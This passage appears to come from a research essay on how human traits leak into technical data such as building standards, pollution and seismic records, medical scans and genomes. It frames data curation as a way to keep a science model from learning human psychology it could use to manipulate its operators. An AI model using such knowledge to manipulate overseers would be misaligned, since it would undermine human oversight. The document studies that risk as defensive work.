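| Round handrails 32 to 51 mm across | International Building Code |
| Controls between 381 and 1,219 mm above the floor, for an unobstructed forward reach | US accessibility standards |
| Equal-loudness curves from 20 to 12,500 Hz | ISO 226 |
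| 44,100 samples per second | Compact disc |
| Three colour-matching curves, and peak sensitivity at 555 nm | CIE |
| 22 ± 2 °C in winter and 24.5 ± 1.5 °C in summer | ISO 7730, for a mid-grade office |

The units are no obstacle, because the SI defines the metre and the kelvin through constants of nature that the reasoner already knows.

**Height.** If nearly everyone walks through doorways upright, most users are less than about 2 metres tall. A handrail helps only if a hand can press down on it, so users must be taller than the rail, which is 0.97 metres high, and are probably taller than 1.2 metres. The 1.2-metre limit is a judgement about how an unfamiliar body would use a rail, and the 2-metre limit assumes that builders don't leave much unused space above people's heads.

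Suppose the reasoner began by spreading its belief evenly over every doubling of height from 1 millimetre to 100 metres, a span of 16.6 doublings. The new range covers about 0.74 of a doubling, or about one part in 22 of that span, so the evidence is worth roughly 4.5 bits in the sense used earlier. The range includes the 170 centimetres that the University of Groningen's *Reference man* gives as the height of the standard person used in radiation safety.

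The controls span 838 millimetres from lowest to highest. If the user reaches both ends from one shoulder without moving the body, the arm must be at least half that long, or 419 millimetres, wherever the shoulder is. If the user bends, the arm could be shorter. The handrails are 100 to 160 millimetres around, so a hand that wraps most of the way around the thickest one is perhaps 120 to 160 millimetres long. An adult's hand is usually a little longer. The reasoner would still not know how many fingers the hand has.

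**Hearing.** People can hear tones up to at least 12,500 hertz, since their perceived loudness has been measured that high. If the compact disc was designed to keep every audible frequency, the upper limit of hearing is below 22,050 hertz. The textbook figure for young people, 20,000 hertz, lies between the two. The lower limit is less certain, because the loudness curves may stop at 20 hertz only because reliable measurements are lacking below that, not because people can't hear lower tones.

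**Colour vision.** The users have three colour channels and are most sensitive to green light. The table for V(λ) runs from 360 to 830 nanometres, but sensitivity falls below 1% of its peak outside roughly 430 to 690 nanometres. Anyone who had only the table's endpoints would think the practical range of human vision was much wider than it is. The exact response of each type of cone is uncertain without the later documents.

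**Temperature.** The users are comfortable at about 20 to 26 °C. The reasoner can also estimate their skin temperature from the met and the clo. ISO 7730 assumes that office workers give off about 70 watts per square metre and wear about 1 clo in winter. Their clothes and the layer of air around them provide about 0.255 square metres kelvin per watt of insulation. If all the heat passed through those layers, the skin would be 70 × 0.255, or about 18 degrees, warmer than the room, which would make it 40 °C in a room at 22 °C. But some of the heat leaves through breath and evaporation from the skin instead. If that share is a third, the difference falls to 12 degrees and the skin is at about 34 °C, which is close to the true value. The assumption of a third is the weakest part of the estimate, because the reasoner would need some knowledge of lungs and sweat to justify it.

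### How the inference goes wrong

The example succeeds partly because its values are well chosen. Some of them could mislead a reasoner that knew less about why they exist. The limit of 1,219 millimetres for controls exists for people in wheelchairs, so a reasoner that took it as the highest point a standing adult can touch would greatly underestimate adult height. A reasoner could also infer from high-resolution recordings, which have 96,000 samples a second, that people hear up to 48,000 hertz, but engineers chose that rate for extra room in processing and for marketing as well as for human hearing.

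Conventions also stay in use after the reasons for them have gone. Compact discs use 44,100 samples a second because early digital recorders stored sound on video tape, with three samples on each of 245 lines, 60 times a second. The 60 comes from the American mains frequency. A-weighting is based on loudness measurements made in the 1930s. Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata (2024), in *Revision of ISO 226 "Normal Equal-Loudness-Level Contours" from 2003 to 2023 edition*, recount that researchers reported significant errors in the international loudness curves in 1985 and that a full revision took until 2003. Sound-level meters still use A-weighting. V(λ), the standard curve for the eye's sensitivity to light, dates from 1924 and appears to underestimate sensitivity to blue, but most light meters are designed to match it.

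A standard can change without any change in human bodies. According to Radiopaedia, the tissue weight for the gonads fell from 0.20 in ICRP's previous recommendations to 0.08 in 2007, because ICRP had lowered its estimate of the risk of inherited disease. The weights therefore reflect, in rounded form, what scientists believed about organs, which is usually but not always close to how the organs behave.

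An average doesn't show who was in the sample or how much they differed. More than 250 people contributed to V(λ), but only 17 to the 1931 colour curves. Among these 17, when Wright's observers matched a standard white, the red share of the mixture ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 because their eyes had different amounts of yellow pigment. The CIE standard represents people with normal colour vision, so it leaves out the roughly 8% of men of European descent who are colour-blind to some degree. The loudness curves describe listeners aged 18 to 25, whose hearing is better than most people's.

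The best-documented standard body comes from radiation protection. According to *The reference individual of radiation protection*, the 70-kilogram "standard man" represented a typical Western adult male and was in use by the 1920s. ICRP (2002) replaced it with male and female figures at six ages, but still took the values from Western Europeans and North Americans, because researchers had studied them most. ICRP acknowledges that the average fat mass of men in China is only about half the reference value. Today's Reference Person, which specialists use to calculate effective dose, is an average of the two sexes and doesn't correspond to any real person. A reasoner could rely on any of these standard bodies for anatomy that nearly all people share, such as the number of lungs, but not for quantities that vary between populations, such as the amount of fat.

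False origin stories are a problem mainly for human auditors. Engineers took the standard railway gauge from colliery wagonways in northern England, not from Roman chariots as is often claimed, and many railways chose other widths. There is also little evidence for the story that QWERTY's designers wanted to slow typists down. An auditor who believes these stories will overestimate what track widths reveal about horses and what keyboard layouts reveal about finger speed. A model that has never read the stories can't make the same mistake, though it may invent false stories of its own.

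### Which values could do without people

Some of these traces disappear under a change of notation, without any loss of information. An angle of 90 degrees is π/2 radians, and any whole number in base ten has an exact equivalent in binary. Lengths in feet also convert exactly to metres, but a corpus that lists many beams 1.2192, 2.4384 and 3.6576 metres long still shows that somebody measured in multiples of 0.3048 metres, or one foot.

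Purely physical quantities can replace sense-based ones only if someone kept the original measurements. A lumen of light is 1.46 milliwatts at 555 nanometres but 13.7 milliwatts at 650 nanometres, so converting lumens to watts requires the spectrum. The power at each wavelength contains all the information in the lumen figure and more. BIPM already calls for such physical units when light affects something other than vision. Similarly, replacing A-weighted decibels requires the original sound spectrum, and replacing sieverts requires the dose in grays to each organ, though the names of the organs would still describe a human body.

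Traces of human perception are harder to remove from compressed pictures and sound, because the encoder has discarded detail that people were unlikely to notice. Storing the decoded pixels in a plain format removes the quantisation table but doesn't restore that detail. A builder who wants images without the effects of compression needs the camera's sensor data, but the camera's designers probably chose its colour filters to suit human eyes.

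Changing the units does not remove what doorways, handrails and office temperatures reveal about people. A doorway 2,032 millimetres high is the same height when measured in wavelengths of light, and 22 °C is the same temperature in kelvins. These quantities are already physical, and the information about people is in their size. Someone building a corpus could delete or change the numbers, but the corpus would then no longer describe a building that people could use.

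## How human activity shows up in physical and environmental measurements

People affect measurements of air, rock and sky in three ways. They change the quantity being measured, as when traffic adds nitrogen dioxide to the air. They disturb the instrument, as when a passing train overwhelms a sensor meant to measure the Earth's magnetic field. They also choose what to measure, where and when, so a rain record may have a gap only because the observer was on holiday.

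### Weekly cycles in city air

Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) comes largely from burning fuel and usually lasts only hours in the air, so the amount over a city closely follows recent traffic and industry. Stavrakou, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Satellite evidence for changes in the NO2 weekly cycle over large cities*, averaged satellite readings from 2005 to 2017 by day of the week for 274 cities. In 115 of them, NO2 on the lowest day was more than three standard errors below the weekly average. In 112 of those 115, that day was a traditional day of rest (Sunday in 84 cities, Friday in 20 and Saturday in 8).

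Nitrogen dioxide levels can drop sharply on one day of the week. São Paulo's Sunday level was 62% of its weekly average, and London's was 68%. Mecca's Friday level was 75%. Large Chinese cities had a lot of nitrogen dioxide but almost no weekly cycle, with Sundays at 97% on average, so a place without a weekly cycle isn't necessarily uninhabited.

The size of the Sunday dip in nitrogen dioxide is also a poor measure of how much people rest. In American cities, the average Sunday level rose from 72% of the weekly average in 2005–2007 to 88% in 2015–2017. Stavrakou and colleagues attribute this mainly to falling local emissions, which increased the share of nitrogen dioxide that comes from elsewhere and has no weekly cycle.

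A cycle of exactly seven days is strong evidence of a society. Sanchez-Lorenzo, Laux and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing large-scale weekly cycles in meteorological variables*, found no known natural process that generates constant seven-day cycles over long periods. Large waves in the atmosphere can produce oscillations of seven or eight days, but their timing is irregular. A quarter of the moon's cycle is 7.38 days, so the moon's quarters drift a full week against the calendar in about 135 days. To stay within half a day of the same weekday for 13 years, a natural cycle would need a period within about a minute of seven days.

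A seven-day cycle that stays regular for years is hard to explain without people counting days, and a ten-day cycle, like the week Revolutionary France adopted, would be just as hard to explain. Differences between cities add to the evidence, since Jerusalem's air is cleanest on Saturday and Mecca's on Friday, and nothing in the chemistry of the air distinguishes the two days.

Weekly cycles in the weather are much more doubtful. In one Chinese study that Sanchez-Lorenzo and colleagues discuss, 8 of 171 stations had a significant winter cycle in the daily temperature range, fewer than the roughly 17 that chance alone would produce at the threshold used. Other studies treated neighboring stations as independent even though those stations share the same weather, which makes chance patterns look significant. Studies that find nothing are also less likely to be published.

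### Vibrations in the ground

Traffic and machinery shake the ground, mostly at frequencies above 1 hertz. The 2020 lockdowns made it possible to test how much of the vibration at these frequencies comes from people. Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues (2020), in *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures*, compared seismic noise before and during the lockdowns. According to Technology Networks' *50% Reduction in Seismic Background Noise Thanks to Lockdown*, they used 268 stations in 117 countries and found significant noise reductions at 185 of the stations.

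The noise fell by up to 50% and stayed lower for months. The drop was strongest at the surface in populated areas, but Lecocq and colleagues could detect it many kilometres away and hundreds of metres underground. A builder therefore can't assume that data from a borehole outside town are unaffected by activity in the town. Noise levels also correlated strongly with independent measurements of people's movements.

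Single stations can reveal more specific routines. *Effect of coronavirus lockdowns on the ambient seismic noise levels in Gujarat* describes an Indian station near ceramic factories that normally run day and night. Lockdown reduced the noise there by 79% in the daytime and 87% at night. Before lockdown, noise peaked between 7 and 9 in the morning and between 5 and 7 in the evening, when the factories changed shifts and a nearby main road was busiest, so the record alone can't separate shift work from commuting.

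Yabe, Imanishi and Nishida (2020), in *Two-step seismic noise reduction caused by COVID-19 induced reduction in social activity*, found that seismic noise between 20 and 40 hertz fell in Tokyo at the beginning of March 2020. The drop coincided with the prime minister's request to close schools and came before most other activity had fallen much. *Urban seismic monitoring in Brasília, Brazil* reports quiet periods during a truckers' strike in 2018 and during Carnival in 2020, the second probably because of the holiday.

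### Carbon and light

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere left a trace in anything that was growing at the time. By the mid-1960s they had nearly doubled the amount of radiocarbon, a radioactive form of carbon, in the air of the northern hemisphere. After most testing moved underground, the level fell for decades as oceans and plants absorbed the excess. Tree rings record both the rise and the fall. Bursts of particles from space can also produce radiocarbon, but one of the largest known, in 774 to 775, raised the level by only about 1%. An observer who knew nuclear physics could infer that somebody had released a great deal of nuclear energy over about two decades and then largely stopped, but could not infer that a treaty existed.

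The atmospheric carbon dioxide record is evidence of human energy use. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the concentration has risen from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to more than 425. The added carbon is too old to contain radiocarbon, so the share of radiocarbon in the air would have fallen if nuclear weapons tests had not produced more. Oxygen has also fallen, as it does when fuel burns. Together, these changes indicate that people are burning fossil fuels.

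Atmospheric carbon dioxide has recently risen by roughly 2.5 parts per million a year, which amounts to 5.3 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning that much pure carbon each year would release heat at an average rate of about 5.5 trillion watts. Fossil fuels actually release about three times as much, because oceans and plants absorb around half of the carbon dioxide and because oil and gas also contain hydrogen, which releases heat when it burns. A reasoner that knew some chemistry and oceanography could correct for much of this difference.

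Satellite images of the Earth at night show where people use energy for lighting. Cities and the roads between them are bright, and the border between North and South Korea is visible because only the South has much lighting. Some cities also get brighter around Christmas or during Ramadan. Light doesn't always mean that people live in a place, though, because oil fields burn off gas and some fishing fleets use powerful lamps to attract squid.

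### Hum, trains and satellites

Power grids supply alternating current at 50 or 60 hertz, and many instruments pick it up. A 60-hertz hum in a recording suggests that it was made in North America or another region that uses that frequency. The frequency also drifts slightly over time, in nearly the same way across a whole grid, so forensic examiners can sometimes date a recording by comparing its hum with the grid's logs. The hum in a laboratory recording may therefore indicate when and where it was made, even if the file lists no date or place.

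Dumont, Bowen and colleagues measured magnetic fields for four weeks each in Berkeley and Brooklyn (*Do cities have a unique magnetic pulse?*, 2022). Mains hum was clear in both records. The Berkeley sensor was 90 metres from a railway, and the variance of the field fell about a hundredfold between 1 and 4:30 in the morning, when no trains ran. The railway also produced a 20-minute cycle in the field during the day.

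The Brooklyn sensor was on the twelfth floor of an office building above a subway station where trains ran all night, and its readings never became quiet. Their weekday pattern disappeared on weekends and on Memorial Day, a Monday holiday. A strict seven-day cycle can't explain the change on that Monday, which fits people changing their schedules for the holiday.

Dumont and colleagues warn that much of the Brooklyn signal came from the building, including its elevators. A reasoner with one sensor could easily mistake activity in one office building for activity across the city. More sensors help. *Network of sensitive magnetometers for urban studies* (2017) describes four magnetometers in Berkeley, whose readings varied with distance from the railway, so a reasoner that knew where the sensors were could roughly locate the tracks.

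Satellites contaminate astronomical images with bright streaks as they cross the field of view. A meteor also leaves a streak, but it doesn't return on a predictable orbit. Dozens of objects spaced evenly along the same orbit are hard to explain except as machines that people launched.

### The microwave ovens at Parkes

For years, astronomers at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded strange bursts that they called perytons, each lasting about a quarter of a second. The bursts swept through a range of frequencies, much like fast radio bursts, which come from far outside our galaxy. The resemblance was close enough to cast doubt on the first fast radio burst found.

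The timing of the perytons pointed to a human source. *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) reports that all 25 perytons in earlier publications occurred during office hours, mostly on weekdays. A larger sample peaked around lunchtime, and the peak became sharper when the researchers corrected for daylight saving time. Fast radio bursts showed no such pattern.

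Suppose a natural source is equally likely to produce a burst at any hour, and a human source does so only during an eight-hour working day. Each independent burst in those hours then triples the odds that the source is human, which is about 1.6 bits of evidence. Sixteen of the 25 bursts appear to come from the same seven minutes in June 1998, so there are at most ten separate occasions. Ten occasions provide about 16 bits, compared with 40 for 25 independent bursts, and multiply the odds of a human source by nearly 60,000.

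In January 2015, a new monitor detected emissions at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, a band used by microwave ovens and wireless internet, at the same time as three perytons. To find the exact source, the researchers heated mugs of water in the site's ovens. Letting the ovens finish normally produced only one peryton in two sessions, and someone was using another oven at the time. In March they tried stopping the ovens by opening the door, which produced perytons about half the time. The staff kitchen's oven produced three at the exact moments when the door opened, and an oven in the visitors' centre later produced six.

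The part of a microwave oven that generates the microwaves emits a short burst as it shuts down, and an open door lets the burst out. The 1998 cluster remains partly unexplained. Eight of the 15 intervals between its bursts were within 0.3 seconds of 22 seconds, which matches the oven's on-off cycle at reduced power, but Petroff and colleagues couldn't reproduce a burst with the door closed. They suspect that foil caught in the door let the signal out.

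Perytons, radio signals produced when someone opens a microwave oven while it is running, are unusual among physical measurements because they reflect a person's state of mind, presumably impatience. Inferring this requires knowing about ovens and lunch. The telescope data alone show only that something nearby tends to produce the signals around midday on working days.

### Where, when and how people take readings

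Instruments tend to be where people can install and read them. More than 12,000 volunteers in the American Cooperative Observer Program record rainfall every day, so a map of their gauges partly shows where people live. Researchers also choose locations for satellite studies. Stavrakou and colleagues generally chose cities of more than 700,000 people, so their list of coordinates shows where large cities are even without the air measurements.

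Gaps also tend to follow the calendar. A volunteer who goes away for the weekend may read the gauge on Monday and record three days of rain as one. Many Australian rain records contain unflagged totals like this, which create a weekly cycle in the data that is not in the rain itself. Sanchez-Lorenzo and colleagues consider weekend recording habits a possible cause of some claimed weather cycles, but an unlikely cause of most, since many of the studies used automatic instruments or well-maintained stations.

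Rounding is easier to detect. An American rain observer dips a stick into the gauge and reads the top of the wet part. The stick has a labeled mark every tenth of an inch, a long unlabeled mark halfway between, and short marks every hundredth. Daly, Gibson and colleagues (2007) tested for observers who favored multiples of 0.05 or 0.10 inches, or who recorded amounts of 0.05 inches or less too rarely. Of 2,807 stations with sufficiently complete records from 1971 to 2000, only 784 passed all the tests. At one station in Oregon, the favored values appeared three to six times as often as the others. All 224 automatic stations they checked passed, which suggests that the observers caused the failures.

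These habits reveal a little about how carefully people work. An observer in Philadelphia, Mississippi, recorded almost no readings of 0.01 inches in 30 years, presumably because such light rain didn't seem worth measuring. At Vale, Oregon, the rounding was strong from 1930 to 1950, mostly disappeared until 1980 and then returned. Daly and colleagues found that habits can shift even at a station where one person takes the readings for decades, so a change of observer isn't the only possible explanation. Climate researchers already have reasons to filter out such habits, and *Downscaled Climate Projections* describes both discarding the worst stations and correcting their data.

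### How much data it takes to detect a weekly cycle

Suppose a station's daily readings follow a seven-day wave that rises 5% above the average and falls 5% below it. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20% hides the wave, and each day's noise is independent of the last. If a reasoner fits a seven-day wave to N days of data, the standard error of the fitted amplitude is σ√(2/N), where σ is the noise. Physicists usually claim a discovery only when a signal is at least five standard errors from zero. For an amplitude A, that requires:

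A = 5σ√(2/N)

N = 50 × (σ/A)² = 50 × (20/5)² = 800 days

Many public datasets contain well over 800 days of readings, which is a little more than two years. The reasoner doesn't need to suspect a seven-day cycle in advance. It could test all roughly 400 periods that 800 days of data can separate, and the chance of noise alone producing a five-sigma result at any of them would still be about 0.15%. Sanchez-Lorenzo and colleagues recommend also looking for six-day and eight-day cycles, because a method that finds those is probably finding noise.

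The required time grows with the square of the noise relative to the signal. If a builder reduces the wave to a tenth of its size, or 0.5%, the reasoner needs 80,000 days, or about 219 years, of data from one station. With 100 stations that have the same cycle and independent noise, averaging reduces this to 800 days. Averaging helps much less when the stations share weather. If the noise at any two stations has a correlation of 0.5, the 100 stations still need about 110 years. The number of independent records in a corpus matters as much as how well the builder has cleaned each one.

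### What a reasoner could conclude

Physical measurements give strong evidence that a society exists, because weekly cycles, holidays and radiocarbon from nuclear bombs have no good natural explanation. The same data show when people are active, where many of them live and roughly how much fuel they burn. In terms of the five grades, these data cover existence and some facts about institutions, such as shared days of rest, but hardly anything about what people believe or how they think.

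Someone with only pollution measurements could group cities by their cleanest day of the week, which suggests a day of rest, but would have no reason to connect those groups with religion. Even someone who knew about religious days of rest could misjudge a country's main religion, because Turkey and Pakistan are mostly Muslim but have the least pollution on Sunday. The measurements also reveal almost nothing about language unless the files include place names or notes.

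For a builder worried about manipulation, these measurements are therefore much safer than programs full of reminders and error messages. The lockdowns are the most dramatic event in the recent data. A reasoner could see vibrations drop in China in January 2020, then in Europe, and in most of the world by April. It could reasonably infer that people had coordinated or had all responded to the same threat, but it could not learn from the vibrations that they were afraid of a disease.

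## What medical, genetic and brain data say about people directly

Doorways and booking programs reveal things about people as a side effect, but medicine and human genetics study people directly. Someone building a science model therefore can't remove the information about people from these fields and keep the rest. The builder has to decide how much biology to include. Strict limits make the model less useful, because a science model trained on no biology can't help anyone cure a disease.

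### Molecules and genomes

A single drug molecule reveals very little about people, but a list of approved drugs reveals more. The list includes sleeping pills, contraceptives and antidepressants. A reasoner that knew what each one does could infer that people sleep badly, want to choose when they have children and suffer from low moods.

A genome contains information about the body, but nobody can yet work out most of anatomy from DNA alone. Some features are easy to infer. For example, human DNA has genes for three kinds of cone pigment, which fits the three colour-matching curves in lighting standards. Traits such as height depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so a model would need people's measurements alongside their DNA to learn to predict them.

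Comparing many people's genomes also reveals where their ancestors lived. The usual method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's DNA varies most and plots each person along the first two. In 2008, Novembre and colleagues found that such a plot of Europeans looks like a map of Europe. *A Quantitative Comparison of the Similarity between Genes and Geography* used nearly the same sample, 1,378 people from 37 populations after exclusions, and rotated and rescaled the genetic plot to fit the map. *Genetic Structure of Europeans* used more than 270,000 single-letter DNA differences and found a similar pattern, a triangle with Finland, Italy and the Baltic region at its corners.

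The genetic differences behind these maps are small. In *Genetic Structure of Europeans*, by a standard measure, differences between any two populations accounted for at most 2.3% of their genetic variation. The maps are possible because many small differences follow the same geography. Deleting most of each person's genome from the data may not remove this pattern, since *Inferring Geographic Coordinates of Origin for Europeans* estimates origin from small panels of well-chosen markers.

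A model given unlabeled genomes would recover the rough shape of the geographic map, but not the place names or which way was north. It could still infer that for many generations people mostly had children with others who lived nearby.

Genomes also reveal information about relatives who never gave a sample. A child shares half its DNA with each parent, and first cousins share about an eighth. In 2018, California police identified a serial killer by comparing DNA from crime scenes with profiles that his distant relatives had uploaded to a genealogy site. Deleting one person's genome therefore protects that person only partly if their cousins' genomes remain. The police also needed family trees with names, which a technical corpus could leave out.

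### Scans that revealed more than doctors could see

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, contain information that eye doctors didn't know was there. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on images from 284,335 patients. On 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, the networks estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age every time.

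For yes-or-no traits, researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Poplin and colleagues' AUC was 0.97 for sex but only 0.71 for smoking, and their estimates of body mass index were barely better than guessing the average. Their maps of which parts of the image mattered highlighted blood vessels for age and mainly the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, for sex. The maps show roughly where the signal is, but not what differs between men's and women's optic discs.

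The age estimates explained 74% of the variation in age (R² = 0.74). If ages in the sample follow a bell curve, the mutual information between image and age is at least ½ log₂(1/(1 − 0.74)), or about one bit. The participants were mostly middle-aged, so the figure would probably be higher in a group that included children.

AI models can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which was surprising because radiologists generally believed they couldn't see race in X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models that achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The models also worked on images from other hospitals.

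Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain the result and mostly failed. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body size gave about 0.65. Hiding the brightest pixels, which removes information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96 in one dataset. Models could often do nearly as well from one ninth of the image as from all of it. They also kept working on heavily filtered images. *Reading Race*, the group's earlier preprint (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports that radiologists couldn't tell these images were X-rays.

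In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues also trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The original network had therefore learned features that distinguish race without being trained to, although this doesn't prove that it used them to detect disease.

Later work makes a purely anatomical explanation less likely. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately and those predictions carried over poorly, apparently because the models relied on other factors that differed between racial groups. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) attributes part of the X-ray result to how the images were taken. If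 so, some of the signal reflects hospital practice rather than anatomy, though nobody has fully separated the two.

Even a chest X-ray that shows no disease can give some indication of a patient's finances. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) used such images from American patients under 65. Their best model distinguished public from private insurance with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 from age, race and sex alone. They suggest that stress, nutrition and access to care leave physical traces in the body. That is possible, but they included images taken from both front and back, and hospitals tend to use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand, so the model may have partly learned to detect which patients were in bed.

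Some scans even contain information about what patients feel. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites a neural network that used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients felt.

### Disease histories

A health record also shows a person's medical history and habits over time. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which works like a small language model whose "words" are diagnoses, each with the patient's age. It was trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants and predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, as well as death, from a person's earlier diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking.

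Delphi-2M's AUC averaged about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 when predicting ten years ahead. Without retraining, its AUC averaged 0.67 on data from 1.93 million Danes. The model also placed related diseases close together in its embeddings, although it was not given disease groupings.

The model was much better at capturing how people in general fall ill than at predicting what would happen to one person. When Shmatko and colleagues simulated participants' futures from age 60, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were right in the first year, and fewer than 14% were right after 20 years. Predictions based only on age and sex were right 12 to 13% of the time.

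Delphi-2M's predictions also reflect how the British health system keeps records. Some participants had no linked hospital data, so those with one hospital diagnosis were more likely to have others on record. The model predicted septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people with none. Some of this difference reflects real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues think some is an artefact of incomplete records.

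Replacing real patient records with synthetic ones wouldn't remove much of this knowledge. A version of Delphi-2M trained only on synthetic histories generated by the original model still had an average AUC of 0.74. The synthetic histories were no closer to the training data than other real patients' histories were, which is encouraging for privacy. Of the five grades, synthetic records may protect knowledge of individuals but still contain knowledge of bodies, institutions and some psychology.

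Some of the psychological information comes from the diagnostic codes themselves. ICD-10, the international list of diagnoses that Delphi-2M uses, has a chapter on mental disorders, and the full list includes a code for problems with parents and in-laws. Shmatko and colleagues also mention earlier models that used health records to predict self-harm and self-esteem.

### Brain recordings

Brain data come closest to showing what a person is thinking, but recent systems recover less than their descriptions might suggest. TRIBE v2, from *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), predicts how the brain responds to video, sound and text, but it doesn't read thoughts. Its developers used more than 1,000 hours of functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, from 720 people. The model's inputs come from other models already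 trained on human language and video, so its success doesn't show how much a model could learn from brain scans alone.

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) describes a study of four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The researchers decoded, in real time, sentences that the participants imagined saying. When participants counted or recalled a sequence without being told to speak inwardly, the researchers could decode only some aspects of their inner speech. They also found a signal that distinguishes imagined from attempted speech, and demonstrated ways to stop a speech device from accidentally decoding private thoughts.

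Decoding is more limited without implants. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* describes a study that used magnetic fields measured outside the head to distinguish five imagined phrases considerably better than chance. Researchers usually train decoders like these on sessions in which they know what the participant is supposed to be imagining. The same words would be far harder to recover from a corpus of recordings that didn't include the prompts.

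### Relatives, germs and doses

If every human genome, scan and record were deleted, data on the other great apes would still reveal much about the human body. Chimpanzee DNA matches human DNA at nearly 99% of the positions where the two line up. A reasoner that knew only the other great apes could guess nearly all human organs and the structure of most human proteins, but it would have much more trouble guessing that humans walk upright and talk.

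Studying human germs and parasites reveals details about people that studying other apes can't. HIV enters immune cells by attaching to a protein on their surface, so the shape of the virus's protein narrows down the possible shapes of the human one. Measles naturally circulates only in people and dies out in isolated communities of far fewer than a few hundred thousand people, so its survival is evidence of large, connected populations. Head lice live in hair and body lice live in clothing, and geneticists have used the timing of the split between them to estimate when people began wearing clothes.

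Drug documents give away the missing animal's size. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration converts a dose per kilogram for mice into a human dose by dividing by about 12.3, and a dose for dogs by dividing by 1.8. Suppose a builder deletes the word "human" but keeps the numbers. If doses are proportional to the body's surface area, the dose per kilogram falls with the cube root of weight, so the missing species weighs:

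W = w × r³

Here w is the test animal's weight and r is the number to divide by. A 20-gram mouse gives 0.02 × 12.3³, or about 37 kilograms, and a 10-kilogram dog gives 10 × 1.8³, or about 58. The guidance assumes a 60-kilogram person. The mouse estimate is too low because mice and people have different shapes, but it still rules out most animals.

Laboratory conditions are further evidence of this. Laboratories commonly keep mice at 20 to 24 °C, which is comfortable for clothed staff, but mice given a choice often prefer temperatures closer to 30 °C.

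### Four places to stop

A builder could remove data on humans, primates, mammals or all of biology from the corpus. In the comparison below, each cut-off includes the ones above it. The first three remove data about the animals themselves but leave in material on germs, parasites and drugs.

| Cut-off | What still reveals the body | What still reveals the mind | What the builder loses |
|---|---|---|---|
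| No human data | Ape anatomy and genomes | Ape studies of rank, alliances and parental care | Clinical medicine |
| No primates | Organs and hormones that mammals share | Rodent studies of fear, reward and addiction | Some of the best animal models for vaccines and brain disease |
| No mammals | Cell machinery in fish, flies and yeast | Learning and social life in birds and fish | Most drug research |
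| No biology | Product dimensions, sensory standards and drug formulas | Code and documents written for people | Medicine and agriculture |

Removing data about primates hides less of human psychology than their closeness to us suggests, because researchers often use rodent experiments to model human problems. In one common test of antidepressants, they put a mouse in water and time how long it keeps struggling. A reasoner could infer from this that the experimenters' own species suffers from something like despair and wants to treat it. The third cut-off removes most of this material but has very serious drawbacks. Even the fourth cut-off leaves every error message and appointment reminder in the code.

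Whether to train models on the genomes of germs needs a separate decision. Developers of some genomic models have already left out certain viruses, but they did so to make the models less useful for designing dangerous ones, not because of what the data reveal about people.

### Is knowledge of the body harmless?

The case for treating this knowledge as harmless is that the dangers Kumar and Garrabrant described mostly involve psychology, and knowing the anatomy of the kidney doesn't help a model predict what operators will approve of. A model can estimate age well from a retina without knowing what a 60-year-old would find convincing. Letting models have this knowledge also clearly benefits medicine.

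However, body and mind are hard to separate, since pain, sleep, stress and addiction involve both. A reasoner that knows people are apes with long childhoods can reasonably guess that they care about their children and their standing in a group. Models can partly estimate traits such as age or income from scans, and those estimates could help a persuader choose whom to target. A model like TRIBE v2 could in principle let someone search for videos that produce a chosen brain response, though predicting a response in the cortex is far from predicting whether someone will change their mind.

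Anatomy, biochemistry and most scans seem to pose little risk of manipulation. Psychiatric records, behavioural experiments and recordings of people's responses to words and pictures deserve the same caution as text about psychology. This suggests sorting biology by topic as well as by species, because a study of how mice learn to fear a sound would probably help a manipulator more than a complete atlas of the human liver.

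Knowledge of the body can still be dangerous in other ways. A system that fully understood lungs and nerves could design a poison even if it understood nothing about minds.

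## What scientific papers and formal proofs record about human thinking

A builder who leaves out medicine and biology can still use physics and mathematics, which don't study people. But people write papers and textbooks in these fields to inform and persuade each other, and much of that effort shows in the text. Formal proofs, which a computer can check, show much less of it, though people still decide which theorems to prove and how.

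### What a physics paper reveals about physicists

The most obvious traces of people in a paper are outside its scientific argument, in the author list, acknowledgements and required statements. Gangloff (2026) studies theorems in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, but uses the closing pages to credit funding from a project on fake news, describe how AI tools were used, and consider whether the work could harm society. A reasoner could learn from these pages that people deceive each other, that researchers depend on institutions for money, and that authors expect others to judge their conduct.

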